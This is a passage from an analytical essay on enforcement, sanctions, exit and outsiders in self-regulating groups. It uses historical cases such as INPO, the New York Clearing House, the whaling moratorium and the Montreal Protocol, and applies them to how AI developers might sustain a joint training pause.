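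The events of 1358 fit Greif's account a little better. If merchants generally expected Bruges to cheat embargo-breakers, Kampen should have stayed away too. Instead, the towns that accepted Bruges's offer were those the Hansa could not expel. But this is only one episode, and Cologne may have had its own reasons. Expulsion may also have worked as a threat even though the Hansa rarely used it, but Bremen's success outside the Hansa suggests the threat was weak.

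### Responsible Care and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Two American industries set up bodies to police themselves after disasters, with very different enforcement powers behind them. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and chemical companies came under pressure to show that they could operate safely. In the late 1980s their US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with the public. Members had to sign up, but in the early years they reported their own progress, and the association did not expel companies for falling short.

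In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of a self-regulation programme with non-members, using data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They found no sign that members had improved faster and some evidence that members had improved more slowly. They concluded that such programmes are hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

Part of the difference may come from who joined. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and their plants may have been harder to clean up. To account for this, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with otherwise similar ones in a 2013 study, and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a companion study, they found that membership greatly reduced accidents. An accident harms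 a company's own plant and workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on others. Codes without sanctions may therefore help companies do what is already in their interest, but do little to reduce harm to other people.

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO sent teams to inspect each plant, including experts on loan from other companies. INPO graded the plants and presented the results at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where those whose plants had poor grades had to face their peers. The industry's insurer also took INPO's evaluations into account, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, could close a plant.

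These pressures did not always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. On 31 March 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then took its complaints about senior management to the company's board. The chief executive left early in 1988, and the plant did not restart until 1989. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the company could no longer earn money from the plant.

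American nuclear plants became much more reliable in the 1980s, but it's hard to say how much INPO contributed. Every nuclear company was a member, so there were no outsiders to compare them with, and the Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Most nuclear companies were local monopolies, so they could share what they knew and take care without losing sales to each other. They also feared that one more accident would turn the public against them all. AI developers may share that fear, but they compete fiercely, as chemical companies do. The contrast between the two bodies fits the view that self-regulation needs sanctions, but it doesn't prove it. The companies in the two industries were too different, and INPO had inspections, insurers and a regulator all at once, so their effects can't be separated.

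### Starting with small penalties

A coordinating body can use penalties that fall between a reprimand and expulsion. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom found that users of long-lived fisheries, forests and irrigation systems commonly relied on graduated sanctions. The penalty for a first offence was often small, and it rose for serious or repeated offences. An offender who receives a small fine learns that others are watching, and the others are reassured that they are not the only ones complying. Members are also less likely to impose a penalty they think is excessive.

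Graduated sanctions also protect honest members who are wrongly accused. Suppose each inspection wrongly accuses an honest member 5% of the time and catches a cheat 50% of the time, independently of other inspections. One accusation is then 10 times as likely against a cheat as against an honest member. Three inspections in a row would all accuse an honest member 1 time in 8,000 and a cheat 1 time in 8, a 1,000-fold difference. If the body saves its heaviest penalty for the third accusation in a row, honest members will almost never suffer it.

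Waiting for a second inspection gives a member that cheats more time to profit. This matters little if the member slightly exceeds a monthly limit on computing power, because the others can fine it and recover most of what they lost. But a secret training run could give the company a much better model before the second inspection. The first penalty for a breach like that has to be heavy, and the body needs stronger evidence than one doubtful inspection before imposing it.

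### Penalties that AI developers could impose themselves

A coordinating body for AI developers could write several penalties into its founding contract, without waiting for a law.

| Penalty | What the offender loses | What it costs the others |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent inspections | Staff time and some secrecy | Inspectors' wages |
| A published finding | Customers, recruits and political goodwill | Public distrust may spread to them |
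| No access to shared safety research | Useful knowledge | More danger from the offender's models |
| Deletion of a model trained in breach | Most of the gain from cheating | The work of checking that no copy survives |
| Forfeiture of a deposit | Money | Little, because the body already holds it |

Of these penalties, a published finding is the easiest to arrange, and METR's contract with Anthropic already allows METR to publish findings without the company's approval. Withholding safety research from the offender is the least sensible, because an accident caused by the offender could hurt everyone.

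A deposit is the closest match to the punisher paid in advance, because each company hands over the money before anyone knows who will cheat. Suppose a secret training run is worth *G* to a company and the chance of getting caught is *p*. If the company keeps the model after being caught, the deposit must be at least *G*/*p* to deter it. If it must delete the model and loses the whole gain, a deposit of *G*(1 − *p*)/*p* is enough. For a run worth $1 billion, requiring deletion lowers the necessary deposit from $2 billion to $1 billion if the chance of detection is 50%, and from about $1.1 billion to about $110 million if it is 90%.

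Deletion would probably not remove the whole gain, because the company's researchers would remember what they had learned and might already have used the model to improve other models. So the deposit would have to be somewhat larger than the second formula gives. No deposit would deter a company that expected to win the whole contest with the run, unless the chance of detecting the run before it finished was very high.

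The contract should also say who judges a breach and where a forfeited deposit goes. If rivals shared the deposit, they would profit from a guilty verdict, much like the Liberian leaders who gained from punishing. A panel on fixed salaries could decide instead, and the money could go to safety research that nobody in the group controls. A company might still reject the verdict and sue for its deposit, so the body would depend on courts to uphold the contract. A state could also add legal penalties.

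### Why the largest member is the hardest to punish

A large member can often hurt the group more than the group can hurt it. Suppose the members pay dues in proportion to their computing power and the largest has 40% of the total. If the others expelled it, they would have to raise their own dues by two thirds to keep the same inspectors. They would also be pausing development while their strongest rival continued. Many would probably abandon the pause, as most groups in the experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues refused to form an organisation when one player stayed out. Expelling the largest member would therefore probably end a pause, though the pause might survive largely intact if the group expelled only a small company.

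Members often rely on the largest among them to punish the others. In an experiment by Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015, *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*), groups tacitly left punishment to their strongest member, even if that person lost money by punishing. Saudi Arabia has played a similar part in OPEC. This arrangement avoids the second-order problem, in which each member would rather leave punishment to someone else, but it leaves nobody to discipline the punisher.

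The European Union ran into this difficulty with the Stability and Growth Pact, which limits its members' budget deficits. If a euro country kept breaking the limit, finance ministers could require it to make a deposit, which could later become a fine. In November 2003 France and Germany, the two largest economies in the euro area, were both over the limit. Each could vote on the other's case but not on its own, and the ministers declined to take the next step towards sanctions. The Union's highest court later annulled part of that decision, but neither country ever paid a deposit.

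The pact had two weaknesses that AI developers could avoid. It required the deposit only after a breach, when the offender could resist, and it left the decision to governments that might soon be in the same position. Developers could pay deposits at the start, in proportion to their computing power, and leave the verdict to people who work for none of them. But the leading developer would have to agree to these terms, and it will have the least reason to do so when it is furthest ahead. The others would have more bargaining power before the pause began, if the leader needed them to hold back too.

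Groups sometimes punish a powerful member. In 1471 the Hansa excluded Cologne, one of its largest towns, for continuing to trade with England while other Hansa towns were at war with it. The Hansa came out of the war with its privileges in London confirmed. Cologne needed access to them, so it sought readmission and returned in 1476. The other towns could risk excluding Cologne because they controlled access to those privileges, which it could not easily replace.

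## What keeps members from leaving

A member that dislikes a rule can break it or leave. Leaving is open, so a coordinating body needs no inspectors to notice it, but its penalties seldom reach a member that has left. The body therefore has to make membership worth more than it costs. If *V* is the value of membership, *c* the cost of obeying the rules and *O* the outside option, a member stays as long as

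*V* − *c* ≥ *O*.

Under the participation condition, a company stays in the body only while membership is worth at least as much to it as its outside option. Suppose membership is worth 8 over the time the company expects to belong, before counting the burden of the rules, and the outside option is worth 3. The rules can then reduce the value of membership by at most 5. If a new rule raises the total reduction to 6, the company gets 2 by staying and 3 by leaving, so it leaves.

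The same limit applies to fines. If the rules cost the company 3, it is only 2 better off inside than outside, so it would rather leave than pay a fine of more than 2, unless the body already holds the money.

A strict rule tends to drive out the members whose compliance matters most, because they have the most to give up. Suppose membership is worth 8 to each of five companies, and each would get 3 by leaving. A cap on training reduces the value of membership by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively, because some had planned far more training than others. All five stay, since none would do better by leaving. If the cap becomes twice as strict, the losses double to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the three companies with the largest plans leave. If these losses also measure how much training the cap prevents, the mild cap prevents 15 units and the strict one only 6.

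One departure can also lead to another. Suppose membership loses 1 in value for each company that leaves. It is now worth 5 to the two that remain, and they will accept a cost of at most 2. The company facing a cost of 4 therefore leaves. That lowers the value to 4 and the acceptable cost to 1, so the last company leaves too.

### The New York Clearing House

New York's banks founded the Clearing House in 1853 to settle each other's cheques in one place every day. The United States then had no central bank, and the Clearing House became the banks' main source of help in a panic, when depositors at many banks demanded their money at once.

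A member short of cash could pledge some of its loans and bonds to a Clearing House committee and receive loan certificates in return. The other members had to accept these certificates instead of cash when they settled the day's cheques, so the borrower could keep its cash for depositors. According to *Clearing house currency*, the borrower usually pledged $100 of assets for every $75 of certificates. If a borrower failed and its assets fell short, all the members shared the loss.

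Gary Gorton described other powers in a 1985 study of American clearing houses. Members normally published their accounts every week, but in a panic the Clearing House released only combined figures so that depositors could not identify the weakest bank. It could also expel a member that broke its rules. An expelled bank would have lost access to the certificates, and its depositors would have taken the expulsion as a sign that it couldn't pay them. Members therefore had the most to lose by leaving during a panic, when the Clearing House also demanded the most of them.

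In mid-October 1907, after F. Augustus Heinze failed to corner the shares of a copper company, depositors rushed to withdraw money from several banks linked to him. The Clearing House promptly used its authority to close or reorganise these banks and replace their managers, and the runs stopped (Moen and Tallman, 1999, *Why Didn't the United States Establish a Central Bank*). However, *Close but not a central bank*, which draws on the loan committee's daily minutes from five panics between 1873 and 1907, finds much that does not fit the usual picture of a united membership.

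The Clearing House had far less control over trust companies. They began by managing estates, but by 1900 they took deposits much as banks did. They held less cash than banks and could invest in shares and property, so they could pay depositors more interest. Many settled their cheques through the Clearing House without being full members.

In 1903 the Clearing House required these trust companies to keep cash reserves, starting at 5% of deposits and rising to at least 10% by 1904. Nine of the 26 companies affected left while the requirement was still 5%. Those nine held $251 million in deposits and the 17 that stayed held $146 million, so the larger companies generally left first. By June 1904 all but two of those in Manhattan had stopped using the Clearing House.

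A rough calculation suggests why. The nine companies had an average of about $28 million in deposits, so a 10% reserve would have tied up $2.8 million. If a company had held almost no cash before the rule and could have lent this money at 5%, the reserve would have cost it $140,000 a year. The clearing service was worth little to trust companies, whose volume of cheques was only 7% of the national banks'. Membership also offered a better chance of help in a panic, but no serious panic had struck New York since 1893. If a panic came every 14 years, the help would have had to be worth nearly $2 million to cover the cost of the reserve, ignoring the protection the cash itself would have given.

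The next panic came sooner than most of them expected. The Knickerbocker, the city's third-largest trust company, suffered a run on 22 October 1907 and closed. According to Runkel (2022), in *United States*, cash from the US Treasury and the banker J. P. Morgan failed to reassure depositors elsewhere. The Clearing House did not know enough about the trust companies' accounts to judge which companies were sound, and it issued no loan certificates until 26 October.

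Some of its members also stood to gain from the trust companies' troubles. In February 1907 James Stillman, the president of National City Bank, wrote that a bank with money to lend after trust companies had suspended payments would have "all the business we want for many years". Moen and Tallman report that trust companies lost nearly 40% of their deposits in the panic and that their loans fell by nearly 37%, while national banks' loans rose by more than 8%. Frydman and Hilt report in *The Panic of 1907* that businesses that relied on the worst-hit trust companies did worse in the following years.

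Leaving thus hurt the trust companies, but the banks could not safely abandon those that had left. By 1907 the city's trust companies had assets of $1.2 billion, nearly as much as the $1.4 billion of its national banks, and their collapse would have threatened everyone. Morgan eventually persuaded a group of bankers to help the trust companies. A trust company that had expected such a rescue would have had even less reason to pay for membership.

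In Chicago, where the clearing house included the larger trust companies, bankers saw less danger in them. But Chicago's trust companies also already held more cash, so the clearing house's rules burdened them less. New York's leading bankers now wanted a national reserve system that every bank had to join. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 compelled only national banks to join and let state-chartered banks and trust companies choose. New York State also raised the trust companies' reserve requirements, as Frydman and Hilt note. Such a law makes leaving less attractive, because a company that leaves still has to hold the reserves.

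The Federal Reserve later had the same trouble with its own members. They had to hold reserves that earned no interest, so the same requirement cost them more whenever interest rates rose. A reserve of $10 million costs a bank $400,000 a year in lost interest at a rate of 4%, and $1.2 million at 12%. Hundreds of banks gave up their membership in the 1970s, and the members' share of bank deposits fell from roughly 80% to 70%. In 1980 Congress applied reserve requirements to members and non-members alike.

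### The Federal Reserve Banks

A member may also stay but refuse to take part when it matters. The Federal Reserve opened in 1914 as twelve regional Reserve Banks, with a supervisory Board in Washington. No Reserve Bank could leave, because an Act of Congress had created them all, but each could decline to join many common actions.

The Federal Reserve's own histories describe how the Reserve Banks came to need a joint policy. In 1921 and 1922 several of them bought government bonds separately, mainly to earn interest. The purchases disturbed the bond market and put money into commercial banks across the country, which used it to repay loans from the Reserve Banks. One Reserve Bank's purchase could therefore reduce another's income. In May 1922 the Reserve Banks formed a committee to buy together, and in 1923 the Federal Reserve Board replaced it with one it supervised, the Open Market Investment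 Committee. A Reserve Bank could still decline to buy its share.

This right mattered more in the Depression. In the spring and summer of 1932 the Federal Reserve bought about $1 billion of bonds to put more money into the economy. The Chicago and Boston banks grew unwilling to continue, partly because they wanted to protect their own gold reserves, and the programme soon lapsed.

A worse refusal came during the banking panic of March 1933. Foreigners and Americans were withdrawing so much gold from the New York bank that by 3 March its reserve had fallen below the legal minimum. The Chicago bank still had gold to spare but refused to lend it. The Board had the legal power to make one Reserve Bank lend to another, but it suspended the minimum instead. New York's governor closed the state's banks early the next morning.

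Because each Reserve Bank could refuse any request, the participation condition had to hold for every request. Over many years, Chicago might have gained from an arrangement in which the Reserve Banks always helped each other. In 1920 and 1921, for example, Cleveland and other Reserve Banks had lent heavily to those in farming regions. But in March 1933 Chicago's own depositors might have needed the gold within days, while any help from New York in return would have come much later.

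Since the Banking Act of 1935, no Reserve Bank has been allowed to buy bonds, or decline to buy them, against the instructions of the Federal Open Market Committee. The act created the committee in its present form, with the Federal Reserve Board's seven members and five of the Reserve Banks' presidents.

European governments were then planning to centralise monetary policy in three stages. Drawing on this history, *Designing a Central Bank for Europe* (Eichengreen, 1991) warned that the middle stage, with authority only partly centralised, could be unstable. It suggested moving directly from national control to a central authority, and giving more thought to voting and to settling disputes.

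His argument is convincing about March 1933, when one Reserve Bank needed another's gold. It is weaker for the Depression as a whole, because the freedom to act alone sometimes saved banks. The border between the Atlanta and St. Louis districts runs through Mississippi, and in 2009 Gary Richardson and William Troost published a comparison of the two halves of the state. In the panic that began in late 1930, Atlanta lent freely to banks in trouble and St. Louis did not, and fewer banks failed on Atlanta's side. A central committee that opposed such lending, as St. Louis did, would have made matters worse. Binding control also did not prevent serious mistakes. Many economists think the Board helped cause the recession of 1937 by doubling the reserves that member banks had to hold.

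### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission, created by a 1946 treaty, has kept most of its members for decades by letting them exempt themselves from its decisions. In July 1982 it voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. Many of the countries in favour had joined recently and had no whaling to give up.

A few whaling countries would bear nearly all the cost, and the treaty let them opt out. Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission* explains that a member that objects to a decision within 90 days does not have to follow it. Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected, though Peru soon withdrew its objection. Each government can also license the killing of whales for scientific research and set its own limit on the number killed.

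The catches below are sums from the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*. They include scientific whaling, and each Antarctic season counts under the year it began.

| Country | 1986 | 1993 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 379 | 226 | 454 | 581 |
| Iceland | 116 | 0 | 152 | 148 |
| Japan | 2,769 | 330 | 640 | 270 |
| Soviet Union or Russia | 3,028 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The table leaves out hunting by indigenous peoples, which the moratorium allows.)

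Norway has relied on its objection. Before the moratorium it killed about 2,000 minke whales a year, according to the Animal Welfare Institute. From 1988 to 1992 it killed only small numbers, nearly all for research. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and has stayed in the Commission throughout.

Iceland did not object to the moratorium within the 90 days allowed in 1982. It left the Commission in 1992 and, according to WWF, rejoined in 2002 with a formal objection, which gave it the exemption it had missed. It began hunting whales for research in 2003 and for profit in 2006.

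Japan first whaled under its objection, killing 5,519 whales between the 1985/86 season and 1987. It withdrew the objection after the United States threatened to shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. Japan then killed 17,637 whales under scientific permits between 1987 and 2019, and shops sold the meat. The yearly number rose from 273 in the 1987/88 season to 1,243 in 2005. The American threat lost its force after 1988, when the United States stopped giving Japan any share of the fish in American waters.

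In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's permits for its Antarctic programme were not for scientific research. Japan killed no whales there in the 2014/15 season, then killed 335 the next season under a new programme. In September 2018 it asked the Commission to allow some commercial whaling again and lost by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the Commission on 30 June 2019 and began hunting commercially in its own waters the next day.

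Japan's catch fell by 370 whales between 2018 and 2022, after it left the International Whaling Commission. The end of its Antarctic hunt accounts for 334 of these. Japan had defended that hunt with scientific permits, which it no longer had the right to issue outside the treaty. The exemption for scientific whaling had therefore kept Japan in the Commission for three decades while allowing it to kill more whales than it chose to after leaving.

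The moratorium still stood in late 2026. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that all 89 members attended the Commission's meeting in Hobart, which ended on 2 October. At the meeting, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a path towards commercial whaling. Grenada, which had not sponsored the proposal, withdrew it on the last day.

The three countries that still hunt commercially have killed more than 44,000 whales since 1986, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). But the four countries' yearly catch fell by about 84% between 1986 and 2022, from 6,292 whales to 999. Demand also fell, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the Commission achieved. According to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026), Japan consumes about 5,000 tons of whale meat a year, down from around 200,000 in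 the 1960s, and its limit for 2026 is 412 whales.

Norway killed only 418 of the 1,641 whales its quota allowed in 2026, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Walfang in Europa* (2026). Iceland cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025, partly because they made too little money, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland kills first whales since 2023, resuming commercial hunt* (2026). By 9 September 2026, it had caught 80 fin whales out of a quota of 150. The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026) reports that the government will submit a bill for a permanent ban in February 2027. If whale meat were as profitable as it once was, the moratorium would be much harder to sustain.

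### Do escape clauses strengthen or weaken control?

An escape clause lets a member set aside a rule without leaving. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argue in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and more likely to last. Governments cannot predict when an industry will demand protection from imports, and a government that could never give way might refuse to sign or abandon the agreement under pressure. But each use of the clause has to carry some penalty, or governments will use it constantly.

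To see how large the payment should be, suppose membership is worth 8 a year and the outside option 3. Obeying costs 3 in most years but 12 in one year out of ten, and the company can't predict which. In a normal year it gains 8 − 3 − 3 = 2 by staying. In a bad year, staying and obeying leaves it 7 worse off than leaving. With a discount factor of 0.85, the later gains from membership are worth at most 6.5, so it leaves in the first bad year.

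The company could instead be allowed to pay a fee to ignore the rule for one year. If the fee were below 3, it would pay every year, because obeying costs more. If the fee were above about 11.5, it would still leave in a bad year. Between these limits, it would obey in normal years, pay in bad ones and remain a member, so the coordinating body would keep nine years of restraint in ten.

Trade agreements offer some support for this view. In a 2008 study, Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt looked at countries with working anti-dumping laws, which let them raise tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices. These countries were more likely than others to join the World Trade Organization. They also promised lower tariff ceilings and charged lower tariffs in practice. Countries that already favoured trade may also have been more willing to set up such laws. Kucik and Reinhardt tried to correct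 for this, but they could not run an experiment.

Sceptics reply that members stay in a flexible agreement because it requires little of them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties largely because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. If so, an escape clause can produce a large membership and a good record of compliance while changing members' behaviour very little.

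The whaling case supports both sides. Exemptions kept Norway and Japan in the Commission, and Japan left after other members had resisted its use of them. But the right to object falls far outside the range in the example, because it carries no formal penalty and never expires. Japan gave up its objection only when the United States attached a penalty to it. An escape clause that ended after a year, or that carried a larger penalty each time a member used it, would have kept more of the ban in force. It might also have driven Norway out, since a clause meant for bad years doesn't help a country that wants to hunt every year.

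### How often states leave

States seldom leave international organisations. *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, examined 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals, roughly three a year. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members and when other states were leaving. The study did not find that nationalism was the main cause. The effect of other states leaving fits the example in which each departure makes membership less valuable to those who remain.

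These figures are only weak evidence that a demanding agreement would hold. They count states that left, but a state can stay and ignore the rules, as OPEC's members often do, or obtain an exemption, as Norway did. Many of the organisations also require little beyond a yearly payment. The data end before January 2026, when the United States announced that it would leave 66 international organisations.

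In later work, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that states often withdraw, or threaten to, in order to bargain for changes. Iceland's departure and return fit this account well. If a coordinating body gives in to such a threat, it may keep that member but encourage others to make similar threats.

### What an AI developer would lose by leaving a pause

A frontier developer that left a joint pause could start training again immediately, but the other companies would probably do the same. As with secret cheating, that prospect would not deter a company that expected to win the whole contest.

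Members would get some benefits that outsiders would not. Business customers and recruits may prefer a company that independent evaluators have examined, and an insurer could charge members less. Members could also warn each other about attacks on their systems. But these benefits are probably small compared with the value of leading the industry, and members could not safely withhold all of them from outsiders. If an outsider's model were about to cause a serious accident, members would want to help the outsider, just as New York's bankers eventually helped the trust companies.

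A company would lose even less by withdrawing from the White House accord, which is voluntary and has no penalties. It would mainly risk political goodwill.

A deposit that a company forfeits if it leaves early would give it a stronger reason to stay. Suppose a pause is worth 8 to a company and costs it 3, so it gets 5 by staying, and it would get 3 by leaving. Halfway through, the company finds a much better training method, which raises what it would get by leaving to 9. It then stays only if it would lose a deposit of at least 4.

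The company would foresee this when deciding whether to sign. If it makes no discovery, signing leaves it 2 better off than staying out. If it makes one, signing leaves it 4 worse off, because the deposit holds it in a pause it would rather leave. It signs only if it thinks the chance of such a discovery is below one third. Deposits can therefore hold a member whose circumstances change, but they cannot attract a company that expects to want to leave. A very large deposit would also be dangerous if the pause turned out to be a mistake, since members would pay heavily to correct it.

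Notice periods would reduce the gain from leaving first. Japan announced its departure from the Whaling Commission in December 2018 and had to remain a member for six more months. If an AI company had to keep pausing for six months after giving notice, its competitors could prepare to restart on the same day, so leaving first would give it no head start. Amodei has said American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a few weeks' head start would matter. A company could break the notice rule, but it would then be in open breach and lose its deposit.

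An escape clause could also keep a developer in the pause when it had a good reason to train. For example, it might need a short training run to repair a dangerous flaw in a model that millions of people use. The agreement could allow the run for a fee, with evaluators watching and a limit on computing power. The agreement should not include a right to object like the whaling treaty's, because the company most determined to keep training could then exempt itself before the pause began.

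## Outsiders, new entrants and control of a bottleneck

Organisations that never joined can undo the members' restraint even if every member stays and obeys. When a cartel cuts output to raise the price, an outsider can sell as much as it likes at the higher price. If most AI developers paused, an outsider would benefit from the lower risk of an accident and could also take customers from the companies that had paused.

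### When a coalition is stable

By the standard definition, a coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The definition comes from *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), a paper about cartels by Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied the idea to treaties, which no outside authority can enforce.

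Suppose ten players can each hold back from something harmful. Holding back lowers a player's own payoff by 10 and raises every player's payoff, including its own, by 4. A player that held back alone would lose 6, so none does. If *k* players hold back, each of them gains 4*k* − 10 and each outsider gains 4*k*.

Coalition members decide together and hold back only if that leaves them better off. Two members would each gain 8 and lose 10, so they wouldn't hold back. Three members would each gain 12 and lose 10, a net gain of 2, while the seven outsiders would gain 12 and lose nothing.

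This coalition of three is stable. A member that left would get 0 instead of 2, because the other two would stop holding back, and an outsider that joined would net 6 instead of 12. Larger coalitions are unstable. In a coalition of four, each member nets 6 but could get 12 by leaving, because the other three would keep holding back. If all ten joined, each would net 30 but could get 36 by leaving.

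### Why larger gains can go with smaller coalitions

With a benefit of *b* and a cost of *c*, the stable coalition is the smallest one for which *bk* is at least *c*. In the table, the cost stays at 10 and the benefit varies.

| Benefit to each player | Members | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | Each would net if all ten joined | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
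| 1.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 5 | 70% |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 30 | 30% |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 50 | 20% |

(With a benefit of 2, the five members only break even. The table assumes that they hold back anyway.)

When the benefit of restraint is large, a small group gains enough to restrain themselves even if nobody else does, and everyone else can rely on them to do so. A member stays in the coalition only if its leaving would make the rest stop too. So the coalition is smallest when the players have the most to gain from full cooperation.

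This result depends heavily on what the remaining members do after one leaves. *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (Chander and Tulkens, 2006) discusses a competing concept of stability, in which a departure breaks up the whole coalition. A member of the coalition of ten would then get 0 by leaving instead of 30, so all ten would stay. But the other nine could still net 26 each by carrying on, so the threat to break up is hard to believe unless the agreement lapses automatically. Barrett also modelled countries that deal with each other repeatedly and can punish free-riders, but only in ways they would not later prefer to renegotiate. He again found that treaties achieve little when there are many countries.

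The example also assumes that each player's restraint adds the same benefit, which isn't true of some dangers. If any one of the ten could cause a disaster that ruined them all, restraint might be worth 40 to each player when all ten held back and nothing otherwise. A member that left would then lose 30, so the full coalition would be stable. AI developers are in roughly this position if they all believe that a single reckless training run could be fatal.

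Rivalry makes it harder to start a coalition. If the benefit is again 4 and each outsider also takes business worth 2.5 from each member that holds back, members of a coalition of five would lose 2.5 each, while members of a coalition of six would gain 4 each. The stable coalition therefore has six members instead of three, and the four outsiders would get 39 each. If only a few AI companies paused while strong competitors continued, they could easily be worse off than if nobody had paused.

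A coalition can change these payoffs by making it less attractive to stay outside. It can cut off outsiders' trade or control a bottleneck they need.

### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it, and it now has 198 parties. The simple coalition model would not predict such wide participation.

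The treaty made parties stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. It also provided for a ban on imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The parties could exempt a non-party that could show it obeyed the rules.

Trade restrictions work only if enough countries take part. Suppose, in the example with a benefit of 4, that members stop trading with outsiders, and each lost trading partner reduces a country's payoff by 2. With five members, an outsider gets 10 by staying out and would get only 6 by joining. Once there are seven members, joining gives it 18 instead of 14, so the last three join too. After all ten have joined, a member that left would get 18 instead of 30. But if only three countries joined, each would lose 12. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by taking effect only after at least eleven countries with two thirds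 of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it.

Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) gives the trade restrictions much of the credit for the Montreal Protocol's success. According to Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996), they influenced South Korea because it exported goods that contained or used CFCs. The parties hardly ever had to apply the restrictions, which could mean that the threat worked or that it was unnecessary.

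Some countries had good reason to act without any threat. Cass Sunstein points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the American government expected large gains from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. It estimated the cost at $21 billion and the benefits at nearly $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. In the model's terms, *b* was greater than *c* for the United States, so it would have held back alone. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) also found that countries had made large cuts before the treaty's limits applied, and that the pattern was consistent with each acting in its own interest.

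Money also influenced who joined. Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to pay their costs. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, but the trade restrictions were taking effect at the same time, so it's hard to separate their influence from the fund's. The restrictions probably mattered most to middle-income exporters, and much less to the rich countries that began the treaty.

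### Hollywood's Production Code

In 1930 the trade association of the large Hollywood studios, headed by Will Hays, adopted the Production Code, a set of rules on how films could treat sex, crime and religion. The studios often ignored it for the next four years. A studio that disliked a decision under the Code could appeal to a panel of producers from other studios, who had reason to be lenient because they might need the same favour later.

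In 1934 Catholic bishops organised a boycott of films they considered indecent. The studios responded by creating an office under Joseph Breen to check scripts and finished films, and they had the association's board hear appeals instead of the producers. They agreed not to distribute or show any film without the office's seal and set a $25,000 fine for breaking this rule.

The five largest studios also owned cinemas. In 1945 they had an interest in only about 17% of American cinemas, but in cities with more than 100,000 people they had an interest in at least 70% of the cinemas that showed new films first. Independent producers could make whatever films they liked, but without a seal they would struggle to show them where they would earn most.

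The studios lost control of this bottleneck after the Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* in May 1948. Over the following decade the five companies separated their cinemas from their studios, and the cinemas' new owners had less reason to turn away a popular film that lacked a seal.

In 1953 United Artists released Otto Preminger's comedy *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal, after Breen's office objected to its light-hearted treatment of seduction. The film was a hit. Two years later the company did the same with Preminger's *The Man with the Golden Arm*, about a heroin addict, and left the association for a time. The association relaxed its rule on drugs in 1956. In 1966 MGM, a member of the association, released *Blow-Up* without a seal through a subsidiary. Age ratings replaced the Code in November 1968.

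Other changes also weakened the Code. Television took much of the cinemas' audience, and in 1952 the Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to films, which made the studios less afraid of government censors. The Code lasted for 20 years after the Paramount ruling, so the studios' control of cinemas cannot have been its only support. Between 1930 and 1934 the studios owned the cinemas but did not enforce the Code. Control of this bottleneck let them exclude outsiders, but they did so only after the boycott gave them a reason.

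### How close the outsiders are in AI

Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier of AI. But a pause by these two would leave out Google, Meta and xAI, which also train large models. If Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a pause would need to include most or all of the five companies.

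The strongest outsiders would then be Chinese. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* lists Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Zhipu among the main developers. It reports that China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a similar average lag of seven months from the research group Epoch. But Epoch compares public release dates, and American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. The ChinaTalk article would therefore add about two months to the American lead.

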